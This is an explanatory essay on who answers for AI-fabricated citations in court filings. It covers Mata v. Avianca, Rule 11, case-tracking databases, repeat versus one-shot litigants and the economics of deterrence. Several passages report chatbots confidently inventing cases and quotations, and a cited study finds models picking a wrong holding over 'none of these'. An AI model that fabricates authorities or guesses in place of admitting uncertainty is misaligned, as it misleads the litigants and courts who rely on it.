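# Accountability for AI errors when most users are one-shot players who never learn

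## What are AI errors in court filings, and who answers for them?

An AI error in a court filing is a false statement of law or fact that an AI system produced and someone then submitted to a court. The best-known kind is the fabricated citation, often called a hallucination, which refers to a case or quotation that does not exist. Such errors reach courts because lawyers and self-represented litigants ("pro se" in American usage) now research and draft with chatbots such as ChatGPT. Judges have responded with warnings and with sanctions, which are penalties for misconduct in a case, such as a fine, payment of the other side's fees, or dismissal.

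AI errors in court filings can involve real cases as well as fake ones. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), an article for the non-profit Free Law Project, sorts these errors by what it takes to catch them. A free online lookup exposes a fake case. Finding out that a real case does not support the point requires reading it carefully, and finding out that a later court overturned it usually requires a paid research service. Only a lawyer who knows the client will notice an argument that subtly hurts the client.

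AI errors, and who answers for them, are best documented in the courts. Filings are mostly public, and the opponent has a strong reason to look for mistakes and can check whether a cited case appears in the law reports. When it doesn't, the judge often writes down what happened, with names and dates. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice about a tax return usually leaves no such record.

### How a model invents a case

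A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text is likely to come next. American legal citations follow a fixed format of two party names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. A model trained on many citations can fill in each part plausibly. Unless someone has connected the model to a database of decisions, no step checks whether the cited case exists, so an invented citation looks as plausible as a real one.

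The way developers score models adds to the problem. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, summarises an argument by Kalai and colleagues that training and evaluation reward guessing. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so any guess that might be right beats "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost three points instead, guessing would beat "I don't know" only when the model was more than 75% confident. Accuracy tests mostly resemble the first scoring rule, but a legal brief is much closer to the second.

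Demir also tested directly for the tendency to give some answer rather than none. Models read 5,314 passages from court opinions, each citing a case, and chose the holding (the point of law the case decided) from a list. In 1,670 of the passages, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a wrong one and added the option "none of these". Six general-purpose models clearly showed the tendency, still picking a holding in 38% to 86% of those passages. They ran at low reasoning settings, so stronger models at higher settings may do better.

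### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) recounts what followed. Avianca moved to dismiss the suit as filed too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of "super search engine". He first asked for the argument, and ChatGPT gave general statements without citing any cases. When he then asked for case law, specific holdings and "more cases", it provided them.

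One of the fake cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number and a Federal Reporter citation that belonged to two different, unrelated cases. Its listed panel was three real judges, one of whom sat on a different court. Judge Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". Schwartz searched for the full decision and could not find it, but did not disclose this. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, filed on 1 March 2023, without reading any of the cases it cited.

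Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases. When Castel ordered copies, Mata's two lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated, and they did not admit the source until 25 May. On 22 June Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm jointly, and ordered them to write to Mata and each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. This is the most famous penalty for AI citations, but Castel imposed it largely because the lawyers had stood by the fake cases. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had come clean in March or April.

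Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his order as an appendix. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the two main legal research services, Westlaw and Lexis, at first added the opinion's full text to their databases, with links from it to other fake cases. They removed the text within days.

### What a signature certifies

LoDuca's signature mattered because of Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, anyone who presents a paper to a federal court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal claims rest on existing law or on a nonfrivolous argument for changing it. Castel observed that a fake opinion is not existing law.

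The duty falls on "an attorney or unrepresented party", so it binds self-represented litigants as well as lawyers. Under an older wording of the rule, the Supreme Court treated a party's signature as certifying the same thing as a lawyer's, in a case about a party who had a lawyer (volume 498 of the U.S. Reports). The phrase "under the circumstances" lets a judge expect less of a layperson, but it hardly excuses making no inquiry at all.

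What the judge must find depends on who raises the violation. If the opponent asks for sanctions, the filer first gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, and after that unreasonable conduct is enough. If the judge raises the matter without such a request, the federal appeals court that covers New York requires bad faith. Castel found bad faith because LoDuca had checked nothing and Schwartz had strong reason to suspect that the cases did not exist. He wrote that "poor and sloppy research" would have been merely unreasonable. A self-represented litigant who sincerely believed a chatbot and admitted the error when challenged might well not have acted in bad faith either.

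The person who signs a court filing is responsible for any AI output in it. Rule 11 lets a court sanction an attorney, a law firm or a party. OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, was none of these in *Mata*, and the court did not sanction it. The same is ordinarily true of any other developer (a company that trains and supplies an AI model) and of a deployer (a firm that builds a product on such a model and offers it to users).

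The rule also applies after the fact, but some courts have added requirements that filers must meet before or when they file. Florida's Supreme Court adopted one in late May 2026. UNC Law Library notes that filers there must now verify that the authorities they cite exist.

### Who bears the cost

Fake citations usually harm the opponent first, and then the judge. Avianca's lawyers had to search for decisions that did not exist, and Avianca's side absorbed the cost because they did not ask for their fees back. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported judges' complaints that fake citations distract from the merits. Castel also noted the harm to judges whose names appear on opinions they never wrote, and to a client who loses the chance to argue from real precedent.

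Clients can lose their lawyer over AI errors. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes how a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute after three filings with inaccurate and fictitious citations. The lawyer also had to pay the other side up to $10,000. But Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher who tracks these cases, told AFP in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits.

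Self-represented litigants are both client and filer, so they bear the harm from a weakened argument as well as any penalty, with no insurer or firm to share them. But they have no licence to lose, whereas a judge can refer a lawyer to the disciplinary authorities.

### The record and its gaps

Most of what is known about the scale of the problem comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that Charlotin started in 2025. It collects legal decisions, not filings. It includes cases where a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on AI-hallucinated material. An accusation from the other side does not normally qualify, although Charlotin makes some exceptions, which he calls a judgment call. Robert (2026) explains in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated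 extraction. Robert gives the latest total, published on 23 November 2026, as 2,334 cases. In October, Demir had counted 2,203, of which 1,264 dated from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

A typical record contains little detail. For *McNae v. ARAG Insurance*, decided in Washington State in November 2025, Charlotin lists a self-represented litigant, one invented case, one invented legal provision, a struck filing and a $100 penalty. The entry under "AI tool" is just "Implied", as it is for a great many other cases. In those cases nobody established which system the person used, and often the only evidence of AI is that the error looks like one AI would make.

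Four entries in the database are earlier than *Mata*, the first prominent case. They date from April to June 2023, in Brazil, Australia, England and the state of Maine, and three of the four filers were representing themselves. That pattern has continued, and Hicks notes that most of the recorded cases involve self-represented people.

An error has to pass several filters before it counts. Someone must notice it, a judge must think it worth writing about, and the decision must reach a place where Charlotin can find it. The last of these filters distorts the American figures in particular. UNC Law Library compared his US count in early June 2026 with the number of decisions that Lexis and Westlaw had marked with a warning about suspect citations:

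| Source | US decisions | Federal | State or territorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin's database | 1,058 | about 720 | about 340 |
| Lexis | 889 | 673 | 216 |
| Westlaw | 797 | 645 | 152 |

The three sources have similar counts for federal courts but differ widely for state courts, where Charlotin has more than twice as many decisions as Westlaw. Hicks points out that the vast majority of American cases go through state courts. State dockets, unlike federal ones, are not kept in one central system. Anyone who uses the database to describe American filers is therefore describing mostly federal ones.

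Coverage outside the United States is thinner still. Vaquill AI, a legal software company, found that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed on 10 October 2026 came from the United States. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is strong because court information is easier to get there. A separate British tracker, which Lee (2026) describes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 cases in October 2026, but it includes both suspected and confirmed cases.

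Charlotin also adds some cases to the database late. At the end of December 2025, Bloomberg Government put the total at about 712 decisions. Demir's October figures imply 939 cases from before 2026, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 of them after late December. The most recent months will therefore always show fewer cases than they had, and an apparent decline may only reflect this delay. Coding mistakes in the database seem to be a smaller worry. For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn reviewed 117 entries for American lawyers and found that two were for self-represented litigants and one was a duplicate.

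None of this yields an error rate. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a software vendor's article, divides the roughly 40 million American cases filed since January 2023 by an earlier US count of errors and gets one documented error per 41,000 cases. But that count includes only errors that somebody caught, and the 40 million cases include those in which nobody used AI or cited any law. Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". He may be right about the errors that were caught, but nobody knows how many were missed.

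### Who can learn from a penalty

Under Rule 11, a court may impose only what is enough to stop the filer from repeating the conduct (specific deterrence), or to stop others in a similar position who learn of the penalty from doing the same (general deterrence). Castel set the $5,000 in *Mata* to serve both aims, although he thought the lawyers were unlikely to repeat the conduct, given their embarrassment and the publicity.

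The legal scholar Marc Galanter distinguished repeat players, who deal with the same kind of case many times and can plan across cases, from "one-shotters", here called one-shot players, who deal with the courts rarely or once. Mata's lawyers were repeat players and had future filings to be careful about. After the affair, their firm expanded its research subscription and arranged training on AI, and it could expect to recover the cost of both over years of later work.

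By contrast, a tenant who fights one eviction with a chatbot's help may never file another legal document after the judge explains what was wrong with the citations. A larger fine would not change that, and it would not hurt more if the tenant is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay. The fine might still deter other tenants (general deterrence), but only if they hear about it before filing. The claim to be tested is therefore that penalties cannot teach people who do not come back to court.

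## Are most people who file AI errors one-shot players?

The available counts are only indirect evidence of whether most people who file AI errors resemble the tenant with a single eviction case. They record whether a filer had a lawyer, which is easier to observe than whether the filer will come back. They also leave open what "one-shot" should mean, since Galanter coined the term to explain who wins in court, not to study mistakes and penalties.

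### Galanter's two kinds of party

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), Galanter asked when lawsuits can shift wealth and power towards people who have little of either. He started with the parties, whereas most analysts of the legal system started with the rules and worked down. His one-shot players included a spouse in a divorce, a person injured in a car accident and someone accused of a crime. His repeat players included insurance companies, prosecutors and finance companies.

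Galanter's definition depends on more than how often a party goes to court. His ideal repeat player has litigated before and expects to do so again, has little at stake in any one case, and has the resources to pursue its long-run interests. A one-shot player's claim is either too large or too small to manage routinely. It may be huge relative to the person's means, as with a serious injury, or so small that enforcing it costs more than it is worth, as with a shopper who got less than they paid for.

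Galanter listed nine advantages that repeat players enjoy, and several come from practice. A company that has had the same dispute before can prepare for the next one, which is why the repeat player usually writes the form contract and demands the security deposit. It builds expertise, has ready access to specialists, and can start each new case at low cost. It also gets to know the officials. Galanter quoted a study of creditors who used the courts to collect from debtors' wages. The court clerk, who scheduled cases so that one or two of the heavy users came in each day, got to know them well and seemed more receptive to their version of events than to the debtor's.

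A repeat player also has a reputation to protect, so opponents take its threats seriously. It can risk a total loss in some cases to get a better result over the whole series.

The remaining advantages concern the rules themselves. A repeat player can lobby for rules that favor it. It can also settle cases that might set an unfavorable precedent and appeal those that might set a favorable one. An AI developer facing many similar suits could do the same. A one-shot player will never face the rule again, so it has good reason to accept a settlement. Repeat players are also better at telling which rule changes will matter in practice, and they can pay to make sure the helpful ones take effect.

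Galanter wrote in a footnote that one-shot players have one offsetting advantage. Someone who expects no further dealings with an opponent "can do his damnedest without fear of reprisal next time around". He was writing about bargaining, but the point also applies to penalties for AI errors, since a litigant who won't appear before a judge again has less to fear from that judge's displeasure.

He called the two-way division an oversimplification and treated the types as two ends of a scale. A taxpayer deals with the tax authority every year but may be able to afford only one lawsuit against it. He thought the most common repeat player was the homeless alcoholic whom the police repeatedly arrest, and who gets almost none of the nine advantages. Frequent appearances in court are therefore not enough to make someone a repeat player in the full sense. A self-represented litigant who has filed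 ten lawsuits may know where the clerk's office is but still have no research subscription and no one to check a draft.

Lawyers are also repeat players, so one-shot clients who hire them benefit from some of their experience, which self-represented litigants lack. Galanter doubted that this makes the two sides equal, because big, frequent litigants can buy more and better legal help. The lawyers who served one-shot clients tended to work alone and process cases in bulk. Many lawyers who file AI errors still fit that description, since 90% of the firms that Pfefferkorn identified were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers.

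### Repeat players win more, but are they more careful?

Galanter presented all this as conjecture, and other researchers later tested whether repeat players win more. Most used decisions by appeals courts, which usually uphold the decision below, so whoever brings the appeal tends to lose. To account for this, Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues (1987), in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?*, used a measure they called net advantage, which is the percentage of its own appeals that a type of party won minus the percentage that its opponents won when they appealed against it. A positive number means that this type of party was better than its opponents at getting decisions overturned.

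They applied the measure to 5,904 cases from 16 state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970, drawing 18 cases per court from every fifth year. City and state governments won 48.2% of their appeals, while their opponents won 36.4% of theirs, giving governments a net advantage of 11.8 points. Individuals had a net disadvantage of 1.5 points, which is close to even. Small business owners did worse, with a net disadvantage of 5.4 points, which Galanter's theory would not predict.

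The gaps were wider in the federal courts of appeals. Songer, Sheehan and Haire, in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?*, used the same measure on a random sample of published decisions from 1925 to 1988:

| Type of party | Won when it appealed | Opponents won when they appealed | Net advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 26.1% | 38.7% | −12.6 |
| Businesses | 30.8% | 33.6% | −2.8 |
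| State and local governments | 45.0% | 29.4% | +15.6 |
| US government | 51.3% | 25.7% | +25.6 |

The pattern survived when they allowed for the judges' politics and for criminal appeals, which convicted people often bring with little hope of winning.

Both teams assumed that governments were repeat players and that individuals mostly were not, without knowing how often any particular party had been to court. Songer and colleagues checked this assumption on a sample of cases from 1988. In 30 appeals involving individuals, they found none who had appeared in these courts in the previous five years, whereas 24 of 50 businesses had. This is direct evidence that individuals in court are usually newcomers, but the sample is small and predates chatbots by decades.

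In *Employment Arbitration*, Amsler (1997) examined a sample of cases from arbitration, a private alternative to court, and treated an employer as a repeat player if it had more than one case in the sample. Employees who won against one-shot employers recovered 48% of what they had claimed, while those who won against repeat employers recovered 11%.

One exception is the US Supreme Court, where litigants with greater resources did not consistently win, according to *Ideology, Status, and The Differential Success of Direct Parties*.

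The bigger problem is that repeat players are also usually rich, powerful or part of the government. In *A Classic at 25*, Lempert (1999) argued that studies of this kind cannot show which of these things wins cases. Government lawyers may win more appeals because they have more possible appeals than they can bring and drop the weak ones. To isolate the effect of experience, researchers would have to compare powerful parties who litigate often with equally powerful ones who don't. Lempert also noted that criminal defendants with previous experience do worse than first-timers, because their records count against them. He suspected that repeat play helps mainly when combined with money and power. Money does seem to buy part of the advantage. In *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, Szmer, Songer and colleagues found that repeat players hire better lawyers, who contribute independently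 to their success.

All of these studies measure winning, not how careful a party is. Some of Galanter's advantages should make a party more careful. For example, a firm that files briefs every week probably has access to a legal database and someone who knows to check citations. But a company that wins by lobbying, or by settling its weak cases, could be as sloppy with citations as anyone else. The theory gives a reason to expect fewer AI errors from repeat players, but these studies don't test that expectation.

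### How many of the filers had no lawyer

Self-represented litigants account for most of the recorded AI errors, but in the United States the majority isn't large. The two American counts below come from Charlotin's database, and the Canadian count comes from Macintosh Zheng (2026), *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*.

| Source | Cases covered | Self-represented | Share |
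|---|---|---|---|
| Pfefferkorn | US, to October 2025 | 160 of 274 | 58% |
| UNC Law Library | US, to June 2026 | about 635 of 1,058 | about 60% |
| Macintosh Zheng | Canada, January 2024 to March 2026 | 87 of 111 | 78% |

The first row is a little rough, because Pfefferkorn took the figure of 160 straight from the database. The total of 274 is that figure plus the 114 lawyers' cases.

The number of recorded American cases almost quadrupled between October 2025 and June 2026, and recorded errors by lawyers grew nearly as fast as those by people without a lawyer. Lawyers are repeat players by profession, yet they still account for about 40% of the American cases. This counts against the view that the problem is mainly inexperience in court.

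The Canadian share is noticeably higher. Macintosh Zheng, a former litigator who is now building a citation-checking tool, searched published decisions for language judges use when they cannot find a cited case. The 111 decisions came from 42 courts and tribunals. Tribunals handle many disputes in which people commonly represent themselves, which may explain part of the gap with the largely federal American record. The Canadian count may also include errors unrelated to AI. The court or tribunal found or presumed that AI was responsible in 82 of the decisions, but did not establish the source of the fake cases in the other 29.

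At most about 60% of the filers in the American record are one-shot players, because that is the share who represented themselves. The true figure is lower if any of them have sued before or will sue again.

### Are the people without lawyers new to court?

The best evidence on this comes from *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), which examines how self-representation in American federal courts changed after the release of ChatGPT. One part of the study uses court statistics, and the other uses the text of complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit.

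The first part covers about 2.8 million civil cases filed in fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, 11.33% of cases had a plaintiff without a lawyer. Afterwards the figure was 16.94%, and by the last quarter of fiscal year 2025 it had reached 22.30%. The share rose mostly because self-represented plaintiffs filed more lawsuits, up from 4,152 in an average quarter to 6,423, while cases with represented plaintiffs fell by only about 3%.

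The timing fits the gradual spread of a new tool. The self-represented share was rising by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before the release and by about three points a year afterwards. Cohen-Sasson found no statistically significant jump at the release itself, and the faster rise remained after allowing for the pandemic. Growth was strongest in civil rights cases and in a mixed category called "other statutory", while the self-represented share fell in immigration and social security cases. The study does not show that chatbots caused any of this, and other changes since 2022 could have contributed.

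People without lawyers bring about a fifth of federal civil cases but account for about 60% of the American decisions on AI errors. The comparison is rough because the court statistics cover only plaintiffs in federal cases. Still, those limits can't explain a threefold gap unless judges are also much more likely to write about fake citations when the filer has no lawyer.

For the second part, Cohen-Sasson collected 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs, filed between the 2018 and 2025 fiscal years in the two fast-growing categories. The aim was to find those that read as if a chatbot had helped to write them. Each complaint got a score built from three features that earlier research had linked to AI-generated prose:

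- sentences of unusually even length
- frequent use of words that AI systems favour
- a more varied vocabulary.

The study flagged a complaint if its average rank on the three features was above roughly the 75th percentile. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored that high, so the meaningful figure is the increase in the flagged share. That share rose by 13.9 percentage points among complaints written without a court's standard form, and by 4.3 points among those on standard forms, which leave less room for a chatbot's prose.

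The flag is only a proxy for AI use. Some flagged plaintiffs simply write that way, and the flag will have missed others who used a chatbot for research or reworded its output. Cohen-Sasson checked the flag in several ways. The flagged share rose closely in step with the number of ChatGPT users, which is weak support because any two things that grew steadily over the same three years will match well. A better check was whether the three features appeared together in the same complaint. They did so 1.33 times as often as chance would predict before ChatGPT, and 2.60 times as often afterwards. That increase is hard to explain unless many of these complaints had a common source.

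The flag also does not detect false citations. A chatbot-drafted complaint that the user checked line by line would count the same as one full of invented cases. Flagged complaints contained more citations, with a median of 6.0 per thousand words against 4.4 in unflagged complaints from the same period. That gives more opportunities for error, but the study did not test whether the cited cases exist.

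The most relevant result, subject to those limits, is that AI-style drafting is more common among apparent newcomers than among people who sue repeatedly. Among complaints written after ChatGPT's release, 79.4% of the flagged ones came from people the study classed as first-time filers, compared with 70.2% of the unflagged ones. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 1.28 to 2.10, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

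Cohen-Sasson, however, classed a plaintiff as a first-timer if the name had not appeared earlier in the study's own sample. Someone who had sued in a state court, in another type of federal case, or before the sample began would still count as new. The sample spans eight years but contains only about as many complaints as self-represented plaintiffs now file in two quarters across all types of federal case, so it would miss most of a habitual litigant's earlier lawsuits. Two people who share a name would be mistaken for one repeat plaintiff, though probably less often. The 79.4% is therefore best read as an upper estimate. The nine-point gap between the two groups is more reliable, since the missing cases should affect both groups similarly.

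Even if accurate, the 79% figure does not show that one-shot players are a majority in the American record. Self-represented people were behind the AI errors in 60% of the American decisions, so if 79% of them were newcomers, newcomers would account for about 47% of the decisions. The same calculation for Canada gives about 62%, assuming the American rate applies there. Newcomers are also not necessarily one-shot players, because they may file other lawsuits later.

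The true share could be higher because the study leaves out defendants and state courts. People choose to bring a civil rights case in federal court, but tenants and debtors are mostly in court because someone sued them. *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* (Engstrom, 2023) cites Pew Charitable Trusts figures of about 4 million debt collection suits in 2013, or one in four civil cases. Those defendants are much closer to Galanter's one-shot player than a civil rights plaintiff is. They are also the people Charlotin's database is least likely to capture, given its thin coverage of state courts. So one-shot players may well be a majority of everyone who files an AI error, even though they are only about half of those whose errors a judge has written about, but current records can't settle this.

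The study also gives reason not to assume that most of these filers are judgment-proof, meaning too poor for a court to collect a penalty from them. Federal courts can waive the filing fee for people who cannot afford it, but only 27.3% of flagged complaints came with a waiver, not significantly more than the 24.4% of unflagged ones. Among self-represented plaintiffs as a whole, the share with a waiver fell after ChatGPT's release. Still, people who can pay a filing fee may be unable to pay a $5,000 penalty.

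Any help they got from chatbots did not obviously improve their chances. Among cases that had finished, courts dismissed 61.1% of those with flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. Plaintiffs with flagged complaints won 6.4% of the cases that ended in a clear judgment for one side, against 8.4% for the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots may polish the legal language without adding the specific facts a claim needs, or that they may encourage people to bring weak cases. Engstrom had predicted that the most powerful legal technology would stay with repeat players, such as the insurers that use a program called Colossus to price injury claims and reportedly settle them for about 20% less. One-shot players have since gained access to chatbots, but so far there is no sign that this has brought their results up to those of repeat players.

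### One case, one filing, one chatbot, one penalty

So far, "one-shot" has meant having one court case, which is close to how Galanter used it. But the argument about penalties depends on the person having no later occasion to apply the lesson, and having only one case doesn't guarantee that.

A single case usually involves many filings. A plaintiff who files a complaint may then have to answer a motion to dismiss, ask the other side for documents, respond to further motions, and perhaps appeal. Even within the single case of *Mata*, the lawyers had more than two months after their first false brief to admit the error. A self-represented litigant who is warned early can check citations in later filings, and has an unusually strong incentive to do so because the same judge will probably read them.

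How much of the case remains will vary a lot. In Cohen-Sasson's study, 47.8% of the finished cases with flagged complaints ended before the defendant filed an answer. Those plaintiffs had few chances to file anything else, although some will have opposed a motion to dismiss. The share of cases that go further is probably larger than the remaining 52.2%, because many recent cases are still open and short cases finish first.

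Some people without lawyers also have more than one case. About a fifth of the flagged complaints came from plaintiffs whose names were already in the sample, and the real figure must be higher because the sample is thin. Lempert mentions litigants who file so many baseless claims that courts know them as offenders. If a penalty fails to deter these litigants, the reason must be something other than the lack of a future case, such as an inability to pay or a sincere belief that the court is wrong.

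Experience with chatbots is different from experience in court. Someone who has never seen a courtroom may use ChatGPT every day for work, recipes and letters to the landlord. For that person, learning that it can invent a source would be useful right away, even if they never file another legal document. Conversely, Steven Schwartz, who used ChatGPT in *Mata*, was a repeat player in court but new to the tool, and his years of filing briefs did not help him. Court decisions reveal little about people's experience with chatbots. Even among the lawyers' cases that Pfefferkorn reviewed, only 34 of 114 identified which AI tool the lawyer had used, let alone how often.

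Finally, a person can file many times and still receive only one penalty, or none. Courts miss some errors and excuse others, so a litigant may submit invented cases in several lawsuits before any judge reacts. This can happen with lawyers too, and Pfefferkorn found five who were implicated in more than one case. Specific deterrence depends on whether the person files anything after the penalty, not on how many times they filed before it, so timing matters a great deal. If a judge strikes out a false brief in the second month, the litigant has most of the case left in which to do better, but if the judge waits until the order that ends the case to impose the penalty, even someone who has filed twenty documents may have none left to file.

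## Why might a penalty fail on someone who files only once?

A litigant with nothing left to file cannot use the lesson, however well the judge explains it. That alone does not show that penalties fail, because courts also penalise people as a warning to others. The full argument runs as follows:

1. Most people who file AI errors file only once.
2. Specific deterrence requires a later occasion on which the penalised person could do better.
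3. General deterrence requires people to know about the penalties before they file, and to believe that their own draft may be wrong.
4. One-shot players have no later occasion, and they lack that knowledge and belief.
5. Penalties therefore do not reduce the errors of one-shot players, who make up most of the filers.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises are worded too absolutely. If some one-shot players hear about the penalties in time, penalties will reduce their errors somewhat. If most filers come back, the failure of penalties on one-shot players could matter little to the courts.

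Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, sets out the theory of deterrence behind Rule 11, which assumes that a rational person weighs the costs and benefits of breaking the rule and holds that punishment deters when it is certain, severe and swift. Rodriguez was writing about lawyers, who have at least enough information to weigh some of those costs and benefits. A tenant who has never heard that chatbots invent cases doesn't know that relying on one risks a penalty, and so cannot take that risk into account.

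### When is it worth checking a draft?

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, treated breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice that people make when they expect to get more from it than from other uses of their time and money. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, give a simple version for someone who cares only about the average outcome. That person offends when the gain exceeds the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. The gain can be the money saved by skipping a precaution, such as pollution control equipment. The time saved by not checking citations is a similar gain.

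A polluter knows that the pollution is happening, whereas someone who skips a citation check doesn't know whether the draft contains an error. The condition therefore needs one more probability. A filer checks when

v < h × p × S

Here v is the cost of checking, h is the filer's estimate of the chance of an error, p is the chance that the court detects an error and penalises it, and S is the size of the penalty. For simplicity, we assume for now that a check finds every error.

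Suppose, using invented numbers, that checking takes four hours, which the filer values at $30 an hour, so v is $120. The filer thinks there is a 30% chance of an error and a 50% chance that the court would catch it, and the penalty is $1,000. Skipping the check then costs 0.3 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $150 on average. That is more than $120, so the filer checks. Any penalty above $800 would have been enough.

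Now suppose the filer wrongly puts the chance of an error at 1% and everything else stays the same. The expected penalty falls to $5, and the court would have to threaten a fine of more than $24,000, larger than any ordinary fine, to make checking worthwhile.

Polinsky and Shavell's basic formula sets the fine equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection. If a fake citation wastes $500 of the opponent's time and courts catch half of all fake citations, the fine should be $1,000. But this works only if people know the odds, because, as Polinsky and Shavell point out, behaviour depends on the chance and size of a penalty as people perceive them. They allow for misperception by assuming that the perceived fine rises with the actual one. That assumption fails for a litigant who has never heard of any fine, so raising the fine doesn't change that litigant's behaviour.

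A belief of 1% would be about right for one model and far too low for others. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked the more than 8,000 case citations the models produced. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or the name belonged to a different case. About 25% of citations were false for the early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024. The rate then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest model they tested.

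Those rates are per citation, and a filing usually has several. If errors were independent, a document with five citations would have a 29% chance of at least one false citation at the GPT-5.1 rate and a 6% chance at the GPT-4o rate. Errors probably cluster in some documents, which would lower both figures, but the rates also exclude citations to real cases that don't support the point they are cited for. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, and current models may do better. Still, a filer who put the risk at 1% would have been far too confident with any of the models in the experiment.

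Some evidence suggests that many self-represented litigants are this confident. Liu and colleagues cite court decisions observing that people without lawyers often do not know that AI can fabricate cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) attributes this to AI models' high scores on legal tests, which may lead laypeople to think that a system that reasons well about law can also do a lawyer's job. That explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from litigants' filings rather than from any measurement of their beliefs.

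Litigants also have a reason besides fines to check their citations. A fake case is unlikely to help them win if the opponent exposes it, and someone trying to keep a home or recover $50,000 has far more at stake than a $1,000 penalty. Some may hope that nobody will notice. But when people with so much to lose still don't check, they more likely see almost no risk or don't know how to check.

The $120 figure also understates how hard checking is for them, because a free lookup cannot show whether a real case supports the argument. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the later models produced more citations per document, leaving more to check, and chose more obscure cases. Other decisions had cited the typical case chosen by GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for GPT-4o.

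### People who cannot pay

A penalty can also fail because the filer can't pay all of it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat liability for $100,000 the same as liability for $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. Shavell calls anyone who can't pay the full amount "judgment-proof", even if they can pay part of it.

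Let x be the cost of taking care and a(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises. If an accident causes a loss of L, the best level of care for everyone together minimises x + a(x)L. A person with assets of y, where y is less than L, instead minimises x + a(x)y, assuming that only the average outcome matters to them. Because they can lose only y, they take less care, and below some level of wealth they take none.

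In the citation example, a filer with only $500 to lose faces an expected penalty of at most 0.3 × 0.5 × $500 = $75, which is less than the $120 cost of checking. A larger fine wouldn't change that, but better detection could. If the court caught every error, the expected penalty would rise to $150 and the filer would check.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate two problems that earlier writers had tended to treat as one. In the "disappearing defendant" problem, the person who caused the harm never comes before a court, while in the judgment-proof problem, that person does but can't pay. A court can try to make up for defendants who disappear by imposing larger fines, but it can't do the same for defendants who are unable to pay.

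Shavell found that the problem is milder when the law penalises only people who were careless. Rule 11 is roughly this kind of rule, since it requires a reasonable inquiry, not a perfect brief. Suppose, more realistically, that a check catches only 60% of errors. Under a rule that penalised every error, checking would cut the expected penalty from $150 to $60, and that $90 saving wouldn't be enough to make the filer check. Under a rule that excuses anyone who made a reasonable check, checking saves the whole $150. A filer would then need a little over $800 in assets for checking to be worthwhile, compared with about $1,333 under the stricter rule.

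It is unclear how many self-represented litigants are too poor to pay a penalty. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented federal plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% afterwards, so a large minority still tell the court they can't afford the filing fee.

One judge used spending on AI to estimate what such people can pay. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes the Michigan case *Jarrus v. Governor* at length in *If You Can Afford ChatGPT, You Can Afford Sanctions for Filing Motions* (2025). A man and his mother, who had a fee waiver, had misrepresented three cases using AI. Judge F. Kay Behm accepted that fining them "may be ineffective" but ordered them to say what they spent on AI subscriptions. The son paid about $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus. Behm fined them $200 per citation, or $300 per person, and warned that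 the court might dismiss the case if they didn't pay.

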